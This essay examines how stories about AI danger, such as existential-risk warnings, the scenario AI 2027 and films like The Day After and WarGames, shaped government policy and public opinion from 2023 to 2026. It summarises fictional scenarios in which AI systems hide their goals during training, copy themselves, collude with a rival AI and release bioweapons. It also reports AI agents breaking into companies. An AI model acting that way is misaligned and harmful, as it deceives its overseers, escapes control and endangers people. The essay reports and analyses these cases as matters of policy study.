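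Harris was broadening the meaning of "safety", which had already broadened considerably. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare current talk of AI safety with the older meaning in safety engineering, where a safe system is one without unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that people now also apply the word to two new kinds of danger, systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as damage to mental wellbeing. They think changes in the technology explain part of this. On their account, neither Harris nor Sunak was defending the original meaning, and a researcher who counts uses of "safety" in official documents can't tell which danger the officials had in mind.

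### Was the frontier focus a mistake?

The Lords committee published its report in February 2024, after hearing from 41 expert witnesses. It called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and told ministers not to let them distract from more immediate priorities. The committee thought it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten.

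The committee treated catastrophic risk separately, defining it as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage. It considered this unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and it was troubled that there were no agreed warning signs. It wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models and called reliance on voluntary promises naïve. Although the peers dismissed talk of extinction, they wanted stricter rules on frontier AI than the government that had organised the Bletchley summit did.

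Several witnesses criticised the government's priorities. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, accepted that safety mattered but said ministers had entered a "tunnel of safety and security risks", neglecting work on skills, adoption and disrupted industries. The Open Data Institute thought large technology firms had shaped the summit's narrow view of risk. Frank describes similar anger among trade unions, civil rights groups, authors and artists. Most of the civil society organisations in London for the summit met at the British Library, because the government had not invited them to Bletchley.

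The budget partly supports these critics. The AI Safety Institute expected about £400 million by the end of the decade, a thousand times the £400,000 the government put into a competition on fairness in AI. But that comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because existing regulators already deal with discrimination and data protection, and the government had also announced £54 million for university research on secure and trustworthy AI.

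Defenders of the frontier focus appealed to that division of labour. The government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, told the committee that the work was still balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, said the threats to national security were urgent and had to come before the opportunities. Frank notes that British officials deliberately chose a narrow subject because the G7 and other international groups were already discussing the rest. Another argument for the focus is practical, since a charity can show that hiring software is biased but can't easily test whether a model helps to make a nerve agent, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

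When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, one peer quoted the committee's admission of a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk and objected that three safe years were not very reassuring to anyone hoping to live longer, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. This is close to Price's argument that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention.

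Both sides have a point, and they were partly answering different questions. Hall was right that a government needs more than risk assessments. But the committee's confidence about the near future depended on what AI could do at the time. It reported that systems able to carry out advanced cyberattacks semi-autonomously did not seem to exist yet, though it did not rule out a sudden leap. Less than three years later, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The institute had begun to test for this kind of danger, though the attack was not an extinction event.

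The committee's main proposal was to "rebalance" towards opportunity, with more computing power, more start-ups and a more positive vision. This was also not quite what critics such as Coldicutt wanted, although the committee did ask for faster action on discrimination, disinformation and child abuse material.

### Opportunity, security and impact

Governments soon began to emphasize AI's opportunities. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. The one after that, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by hand-wringing.

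About 60 countries signed a statement in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement covered inequality, work and energy use much more than extinction, so the refusals were hardly a victory for people worried about present harms.

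Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, but he kept the centre's tests for cyber and biological risks.

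These changes are a rough test of whether talk of extinction had been keeping bias off the agenda. If it had, bias should have received more attention once governments lost interest in extinction. Instead, officials explicitly dropped bias and kept testing frontier models under a tougher-sounding name. Two institutes are a small sample, and both countries had changed governments in the meantime. Still, the promise of economic growth seems to have been the main competitor of both stories in 2025.

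India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. Only one of its seven working groups had safety in its title. The others covered subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and wider access to computing power. The stated agenda was closer to what the people in the British Library had asked for than anything at Bletchley, although it focused more on sharing the benefits of AI than on holding companies responsible for its harms.

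### "Super Intelligence" in Washington and Beijing

In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump proposed renaming artificial intelligence. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. According to the order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term for now covers exactly the technologies that American law already calls artificial intelligence, which can include spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a new legal definition.

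Superintelligence has been the central idea of the existential-risk narrative for decades. Trump has adopted the word without the warning, and has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* notes. A count of the word in American government documents would show a huge increase in the autumn of 2026, but this wouldn't be evidence that officials had become more worried about existential risk. The public has been slow to adopt the term. In a poll mentioned in the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

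On the day he signed the order, Trump and six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and on models that hack or gain access to systems they should not enter
- an internal team to check that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

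Crowell & Moring's summary includes nothing on discrimination or jobs. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but they seem to have no legal force. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing published so far gives the group a role in enforcing the accord. The group's official purpose is to keep America in the lead, so the safety promises were presented as part of a story about a race.

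The Chinese government has kept the term "artificial intelligence" in its name for talks with the United States. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start what China's foreign ministry called an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After they met again in September, the Americans announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Two days later its spokesman again called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

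The talks progressed in November, but the two sides did not settle the name. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they would set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that "SI" makes, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted "AI" to remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

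Despite the difference in names, the two governments have discussed the same dangers, autonomous weapons and uncontrolled agents, both of which are on the frontier list. But agreement in a meeting does not mean rules will soon follow. On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

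### Did governments stop passing laws on present harms?

If attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms in government, legislators who pass laws on frontier AI are likely to neglect those harms. The table lists some of the main laws that American and European legislators passed, or that took effect, in 2025 and 2026. It leaves out many smaller state laws.

| Harm addressed | Law | Date |
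|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | EU AI Act: duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies from August 2025 |
| | California: published safety plans and incident reports (SB 53) | In force January 2026 |
| | New York: safety plans and incident reports (RAISE Act) | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 |
| | Illinois: safety audits of frontier developers | Passed 2026 |
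| Manipulation and surveillance | EU AI Act: bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work | Applies from February 2025 |
| Sexual images made without consent | United States: Take It Down Act, with removal within 48 hours | Signed May 2025, removal duty from May 2026 |
| | EU: ban on AI-made intimate imagery | Applies from December 2026 |
| Harm to children and vulnerable users | California: safeguards for companion chatbots | In force January 2026 |
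| | Illinois: ban on therapy by AI | In force August 2025 |
| Unfair treatment at work | Illinois: ban on discrimination through AI in hiring and employment | In force January 2026 |
| | California: ban on firing decisions made by AI alone | Passed 2026 |

Both kinds of law passed, often in the same place. California and Illinois appear in both halves of the table. This rules out the strongest version of the displacement claim, that a legislature worried about catastrophe has no time for anything else. It also fits the idea that the two concerns can reinforce each other. In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. Child safety campaigners and people who fear extinction had both fought the ban, which would have threatened most of the American laws in the table.

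The table can't show which laws would have passed if nobody had talked about extinction. It also counts a demanding law the same as a nearly empty one, and doesn't measure enforcement. It omits bills that failed, and including them can change the conclusion. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier safety bill and signed several laws on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed a frontier safety law and vetoed an earlier bill against automated firing. Someone who looked only at 2024 could conclude that present harms were drawing attention away from catastrophe, or the reverse from 2025 alone.

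A list of new laws also leaves out delays. The European package that banned AI-made intimate imagery also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). This is a loss for people concerned about biased hiring, but fear of extinction had little to do with it. The European Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards were late and businesses complained about the burden.

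### How to tell whether a story caused a policy

Process tracing offers some ways to check whether a story influenced a decision. The first check is timing, because a story can't have caused a decision that officials had already made. Scholars call this a hoop test, meaning that an explanation must pass it to survive, but passing proves little. A "smoking gun" is stronger evidence, such as a passage in a draft, a set of minutes or someone's testimony that would be surprising if the story had made no difference. The investigator also has to compare the story with rival causes and look for evidence that only one of them would explain.

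Sunak announced the Bletchley summit after the story of AI as an existential threat had reached him, so the timing is consistent with the story having influenced him. The announcement came eight days after the extinction statement, the most famous version of the story, which is very little time to plan a summit. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned "existential threats". The government had also promised in its 2021 National AI Strategy to take the long-term risk from AI with the wrong goals seriously, though hardly anyone noticed at the time.

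Some evidence suggests that these stories influenced the British government. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full, but he might well have done so even if he had chosen the subject for other reasons. If the chance of his quoting it was 90% if the statement had influenced him and 60% if it hadn't, then by Bayes' rule the quotation multiplies the odds of influence by only 1.5. The change in the taskforce's purpose is better evidence. In April ministers wanted it to build British AI and encourage people to use it, and by September they wanted it to look for dangers. In between, they chose Hogarth to lead it, two months after he published a widely read essay in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI".

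ChatGPT is the most obvious alternative cause. In a hearing published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Lords committee said her inquiry was looking at large language models not least because ChatGPT had brought them to public attention. ChatGPT's release explains why governments suddenly had to say something about AI, but not why the British chose to talk about frontier safety. French ministers had seen the same chatbot and the same open letters, yet in November 2023 they were trying, with Germany and Italy, to soften the EU's planned rules for foundation models. France had its own promising AI company, Mistral, to protect.

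Lobbying is harder to separate from the story, because the executives who met Sunak in May were among the people telling it. If they persuaded him, both the lobbying and the story had an effect. Sunak also had political reasons to want a summit, because Britain needed a role after leaving the European Union and he faced an election within about a year.

ChatGPT probably put AI on the British government's agenda, and the existential-risk narrative probably had a large influence on what the summit was about. Drafts of the summit's agenda could confirm or refute this, but Britain normally doesn't open government files for about 20 years.

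Changes of government strengthened the 2025 shift but did not start it. The Lords had asked for a more positive vision while the Conservatives were still in power, and governments were already calling the French event an "action" summit in May 2024. Labour then won the British election in July 2024 on a promise of growth, and Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025.

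Commercial interests and the fear of falling behind explain more of the change. France wanted investment, Britain wanted growth, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model that alarmed American investors. Vance's speech drew on the opportunity story, but it shows only how he justified the policy. The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley came out shortly before the Paris summit and described growing evidence of some risks, including AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, so the change can't be explained by new evidence that AI had become safer. The opportunity story probably helped governments justify a turn away from safety that they already wanted to make.

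The same president who had no patience with warnings about AI in 2025 signed promises about runaway models a year and a half later, in the American accord of 2026. He still disliked the story, but AI agents had since broken into real companies, and his party was five weeks from a midterm election in which it would suffer losses, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports. Either the break-ins or the election could have moved him without the existential-risk narrative, although people who had heard that narrative for three years may have understood the break-ins differently from people who had not.

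## Do films, books and scenarios influence the people who make policy?

A story's influence on government is easier to trace when an official watched or read it on a known date. The best-documented example is *The Day After*, in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and the people of nearby Lawrence, Kansas, die in the blasts or sicken from radiation. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched, more than had watched any earlier television film, according to Overpeck's *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (2012). President Ronald Reagan had watched the film six weeks earlier and written about it in his diary.

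### What *The Day After* did to its audience

Supporters of a nuclear freeze, who wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives expected panic. A doctors' group that opposed nuclear weapons cleared its members' schedules for the next day so they could help distraught viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. Views on armaments and nuclear war hardly changed. The one surprise was that the film helped Reagan, which the researchers called a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. They also looked for signs of action in messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against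 nuclear weapons. Overpeck reports that ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers.

However, people questioned early that evening had already seen weeks of publicity about the film, so the survey could measure only the additional effect of two hours of viewing.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, used an earlier baseline, surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. By the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and they felt less able to help prevent it. They also thought they were less likely to survive one, and fewer wanted to. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

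Many of these changes also occurred among people who had not watched the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the controversy around it. That is plausible, but other news could also have affected both groups. In the week of the broadcast, American Pershing II missiles began to arrive in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

The two studies are compatible, because people can worry more about nuclear war without changing their minds about what to do about it. The film seems to have given both sides more reason to believe what they already believed. Overpeck describes two families on a television news programme. The pro-freeze family thought the film was a slap in the face to complacent people, while the other called it propaganda intended to make Americans disarm. The public's fear of nuclear war had already peaked in 1982, before the film came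 out, according to survey data in a master's thesis by Powell.

### Did it change Reagan's mind?

Large claims about the film's influence usually concern Reagan. Craig (2023) writes in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including Reagan's viewing of the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". CNN's Brian Lowry goes further in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, writing that the film "almost surely" helped to hasten the end of the Cold War.

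Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 10 October. In his diary for that day, published by his foundation as *Diary Entry*, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". People who credit the film with changing his policy often quote these words, but he also wrote that he could not say whether it would help the "anti nukes", and that his own reaction was that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. The diary is strong evidence that the film upset him, but the policy he described in it was one he already held.

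Reagan's staff worried about how the film would affect the public. On 3 November, Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, sent a memo to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers. In the memo, also titled *The Day After* (Hopkins, 1983), he expected the film to have a significant effect on public opinion and wanted the president to speak on television for five minutes immediately before it. In the terms of the Narrative Policy Framework, Hopkins kept the film's victims but changed its moral. His draft speech accepted that nuclear war would be horrifying, then argued that everything in the film could happen under a nuclear freeze. He also drafted a newspaper article that told conservatives not to complain about the film's politics or weak dialogue, and sketched a different plot in which a freeze leads to the same war.

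Reagan did not give the speech, but his secretary of state, George Shultz, made much the same case on ABC straight after the film. *The Day After* influenced what officials said because they expected it to change public opinion. Communication researchers call this the influence of presumed influence. The surveys suggest that the film changed public opinion little.

Whether the film influenced nuclear policy is part of a larger dispute about Reagan. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* describes the political scientist Beth Fischer's argument that his administration reversed its Soviet policy in ten weeks. On 31 October 1983, three weeks after Reagan watched the film, a senior official called the Soviet Union the greatest threat to world security. On 16 January 1984, Reagan stressed what the two countries had in common. The film did not change the government's public line at once, though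 the official might not have known that the president was having second thoughts.

Fischer's reversal also has a rival explanation. In early November, the Soviet military nearly mistook Able Archer, a NATO exercise, for preparations for a first strike. On 18 November Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that America ought to reassure them. The same day he discussed a private channel to Moscow with Shultz, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). The diary entry and the discussion are closer to a change of policy than anything he wrote about the film. But the war scare's influence on Reagan is also disputed. In 1988 Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser in late 1983, discounted the effect that a double agent's reports about Soviet fears had on Reagan, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Slate quotes McFarlane as later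 recalling that the reports did bother the president.

Other historians put less weight on that autumn. In *Engaging the Evil Empire*, Miles (2020) argues that Reagan consistently combined military pressure with overtures to Moscow. If so, there was no reversal to explain. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) stresses Reagan's desire to abolish nuclear weapons. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Lawrence Wittner gives part of the credit to critics of the arms race and says interviews with officials from the period support him.

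Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on putting the missiles in Europe. He also asked for faster research on missile defence, but he had announced that project seven months before he saw the film. The film probably strengthened his horror of nuclear war, and that horror may have mattered when he negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev a few years later. But it would be hard to name a decision he would have made differently without the film.

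### WarGames and the first directive on hacking

Reagan also watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, on the weekend it was released, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. At a White House meeting on 8 June, Reagan described the plot at length to cabinet members and congressmen, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought.

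In September 1984, 15 months after the screening, Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, which Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls the first White House policy directive on hacking. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey had given Reagan's question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), and that Latham became the directive's main author. This link makes the film's influence more plausible, although 15 months is long enough for other causes to have played a part. No comparable link exists between *The Day After* and an arms treaty.

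Most retellings, including those cited here, draw on Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so they should be counted as a single source. Latham had also worked for the NSA, and the directive put that agency in charge of protecting computers across government and business. He might have wanted a directive like this anyway and used the president's interest to get it.

Specialists already knew of the danger. Willis Ware, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, had been warning for more than a decade that outsiders could break into any computer connected to a telephone line. The screenwriters consulted him, and he convinced them that their plot was plausible, according to SlashFilm's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie*. An accurate warning reached the president through a thriller after few people had acted on it for years. The film prompted the question, and officials checked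 before answering it. The directive didn't last in its original form, because a congressman who disliked giving a spy agency such power over civilian computers got a law passed that overrode it.

*WarGames* may have had more effect on policy than *The Day After* because it raised a question that Reagan's staff could answer. *The Day After* showed that a nuclear war would be terrible, but Reagan already knew that, and his generals could not solve the problem in a week.

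### Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The same day, Fortune (2023) reported that one weekend at Camp David he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. The source was Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him and said that "if he hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

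Two days later, another Fortune article said that the film had "helped inspire" the order. Reed had not said that, and his words imply that Biden was already worried. Reed made the remark to the Associated Press, which also described other influences. The Independent recounts that Biden had met his science advisers twice to discuss AI and had raised it at two cabinet meetings. On 21 July, nine days after the film reached American cinemas, the White House had also announced that it was preparing an executive order.

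Reed was in the room, so there is no reason to doubt that Biden saw the film and reacted to it. The film might have made him impatient with slow officials, but nobody has pointed to a clause in the order that he added or strengthened because of it.

### AI 2027 and its most prominent reader

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is arguably more about policy. It is a scenario, a month-by-month story of one way the future might go. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems to speed up its own research. In early 2026, these systems make its progress 50% faster. China steals one of the models in February 2027, and by March a newer model has made OpenBrain's progress four times as fast.

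By September the company has a model, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person. The company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working towards its own goals. In October somebody leaks the evidence to the press, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China. The company's AI secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, and the company builds more transparent models that stay under human control, although a handful of people end up with enormous power. The co-authors say the second ending is not a recommendation.

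The story comes with five supporting forecasts, which cover computing power, when AI will be able to automate programming, how fast progress would go after that, what goals AI systems might have, and how well companies could protect the systems from theft. Sceptics can therefore challenge a particular assumption, which is difficult with *The Terminator*. The branching plot also gives officials an unusually clear role, because the ending depends on a committee vote.

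On 15 May the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which he asked Kokotajlo early on when Skynet would be fully operational. Six days later he published an interview with JD Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Vance said he had read the paper by the man Douthat had just interviewed, clearly meaning *AI 2027*, though he did not name it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

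Vance's answer closely resembles the committee's reasoning in the "race" ending, though he could have reached it independently. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which called for less regulation and for research on making AI easier to understand and control. Such research fits the concerns in *AI 2027*, but many researchers and companies had wanted it for years.

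Vance has since become more openly uneasy about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he spoke in a podcast interview of "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, and contrasts this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. A summary of The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) says it isn't clear how his thinking might translate into policy. First-hand evidence therefore shows that *AI 2027* reached a vice-president within seven weeks, but no decision is known to have followed from it.

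### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In their book, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares make their case through stories as well as argument. Many chapters open with a parable. In one, birdlike aliens think it is obvious that a proper nest must contain a prime number of stones, and they are surprised that other intelligent creatures might not care. The parable is meant to make readers question the assumption that any intelligent machine would come to value what people value. It can illustrate how a machine might not, but it can't prove the claim, since Yudkowsky and Soares decided what the aliens would want.

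The middle of the book is a longer story about a company called Galvanic and its model, Sable. Sable hides its intentions during training, spreads copies of itself, and earns money and recruits helpers online. It then releases an engineered disease, so that the survivors depend on AI for treatment, and in the end it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't predicting these particular events. They compare the situation to chess, where a beginner facing a far stronger player can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. That is a fair defence of inventing details, but the details also make the story persuasive. A reader who finds each step convincing may forget that the reasons for being confident humanity would lose have to come from the rest of the book.

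There is little public evidence that either work changed what legislators did. Thirteen days after the book came out, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make companies submit advanced AI to government tests, including tests for loss of control. The bill may not have been a response to the book, since the same two senators had proposed a licensing system for AI in September 2023. In Britain, ControlAI was already recruiting parliamentarians to its campaign in early 2025, before either work appeared.

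The book may still have helped in ways that don't appear in bills, by giving a nervous legislator something to hand to a colleague or a reason to invite Soares to a meeting. Judging by his Harvard audience, such a meeting could change a newcomer's mind. To show that this happened in a legislature, researchers would need staff emails, or interviews in which members explain a vote they had not planned to cast.

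### The AI Doc and its campaign

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and later streamed on Peacock. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father when he began work on it, and he asks experts what kind of world his child will inherit. The interviewees include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as researchers and critics of the industry. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, presents AI as an arms race. He argues that companies and countries will behave differently only when they fear a shared defeat more than losing to each other, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026).

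The approach uses one worried father to represent everybody, which makes it closer to Ward's single-victim stories than to a lecture on superintelligence. Not all critics liked it. Pulliam-Moore (2026), reviewing it for The Verge, called it a "hype piece for doomers and accelerationists alike", with too much access and not enough thought. Stanley makes a similar point about accounts of AI's promise and its dangers.

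The campaign attached to the film is broader than the film's subtitle suggests. On a page titled *The AI Doc*, the Center for Humane Technology offers viewers a discussion guide, a policy plan and a movement to join. Its seven principles include safety tests, legal liability, protection for work and privacy, and international limits on AI, and none mentions extinction. It lists allies as varied as the Center for AI Safety, a children's charity, a Buddhist group and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank.

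Campaigners also took the film to people who might influence policy. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Screening of The AI Doc* advertised an opening-night showing in Georgetown, in Washington, followed by a Q&A with the group's policy director and other campaigners. In May, The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026) used the film to argue that Congress must not stay passive. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies republished the article on its website, so it is better evidence of the campaign's aims than of Congress's actions.

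No one seems to have published a survey of viewers before and after the film, and no official has publicly credited it with a decision. A survey now could not isolate the film's effect, because AI agents attacked Hugging Face less than four months after its release. Researchers studying *The Day After* collected their baseline before it aired.

### Which cases hold up?

| Story and audience | Evidence that it reached them | Decision that followed | Strength of the case |
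|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames*, Reagan | Accounts of the meeting where he asked about it | Directive on computer security, mainly written by the official assigned to answer him | Strong for putting the issue on the agenda |
| *The Day After*, Reagan | His diary, written the same day | None that can be clearly attributed to it | Strong for mood, disputed for policy |
| *AI 2027*, Vance | His own statement in an interview | None known | Strong for exposure only |
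| *Dead Reckoning*, Biden | An aide who watched it with him | An order already in preparation | Anecdote |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, legislators | Little public evidence | A Senate bill with older origins | Weak |
| *The AI Doc*, Congress | Screenings and articles by campaigners | None known | Too early to judge |

Even the strong cases may mislead, because we hear only about the films that leaders mention. The Reagans watched more than 300 films at Camp David, and historians of policy mostly write about two of them. Suppose each film had a 1% chance of resembling, by luck, some decision Reagan made in the next year or two. Among 300 films, we would expect about three such coincidences, and the chance of at least one would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A match between a film and a later policy is therefore weak evidence by itself. The *WarGames* case is more convincing because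 of Latham's role.

Journalists add to the problem by picking the most entertaining details. Reed probably told reporters about many briefings, but a president watching a Tom Cruise film makes a better story than a meeting with scientists. An aide also risks little by telling the film story, since it makes the president sound human.

Selection can also hide influence. An official who got an idea from a thriller might be embarrassed to admit it, or might remember the idea as his own, so some influence probably goes unrecorded. A fairer study would start with everything a leader watched, before looking at any decisions. The Reagan Library has published a list of the films the Reagans saw. Researchers could pick out the films that touch on policy and search the files for questions, memos and assignments in the weeks after each screening, recording also the screenings after which they found nothing.

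## Has public opinion followed the stories or the events?

Opinion polls are the main record of how people outside government have responded to talk of AI's dangers. In 2026 AI agents broke into real companies, and staff at a leading laboratory warned that AI could kill everyone. American polls from that autumn show a lot of worry. But pollsters ask very different questions, and readers can easily mistake a difference between two questions for a change in public opinion.

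### The longest series on AI and extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022. Participants list, in order of probability, three events that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The question does not mention AI. The organisation counts people as aware of the risk from AI if it is among their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" does not.

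| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±5 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±6 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6 |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7 |

The margins assume 300 participants in each survey. On that basis, the two latest rises are unlikely to be due to chance, the first rise is borderline, and the change between 2023 and 2024 could easily be noise.

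The Observatory recruits through Prolific, so its participants, like Hoes and Gilardi's, may know more about AI than most people do. It admits that some don't take the questions seriously, and it doesn't attach much meaning to the 34% by itself. When the figure was 24%, Otto thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). The word "aware" also assumes that the danger is real, but the answers show only that people thought of it.

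The figure barely moved between the surveys of April 2023 and April 2024, although the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit both fell between them. That counts against the idea that a famous warning is enough to change the public's mind. The pause letter came just before the April 2023 survey, so any effect it had is hard to separate from ChatGPT's. The figure then rose nine points between April 2024 and December 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, which doesn't fit a theory based only on dramatic incidents either.

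### What comes to mind and what people accept

An open-ended survey question tests whether people think of AI unprompted, while a question that names AI tests whether they accept an idea someone else has raised, which is much easier. Someone who has never connected AI with extinction may still find the connection plausible on hearing it. Someone who lists AI third, after nuclear war and climate change, may think there is only a tiny chance that any of them will cause extinction.

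Surveys from April 2023 produced very different results. In the Observatory's survey, 12% named AI among their three causes. The research group Rethink Priorities also recruited through Prolific that month, but gave 2,444 Americans a list and asked for the single most likely cause of extinction. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 4% would pick AI and 42% nuclear war. When asked directly about AI, 9% thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. In a YouGov poll from about the same time, which gave no time limit, 44% called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely.

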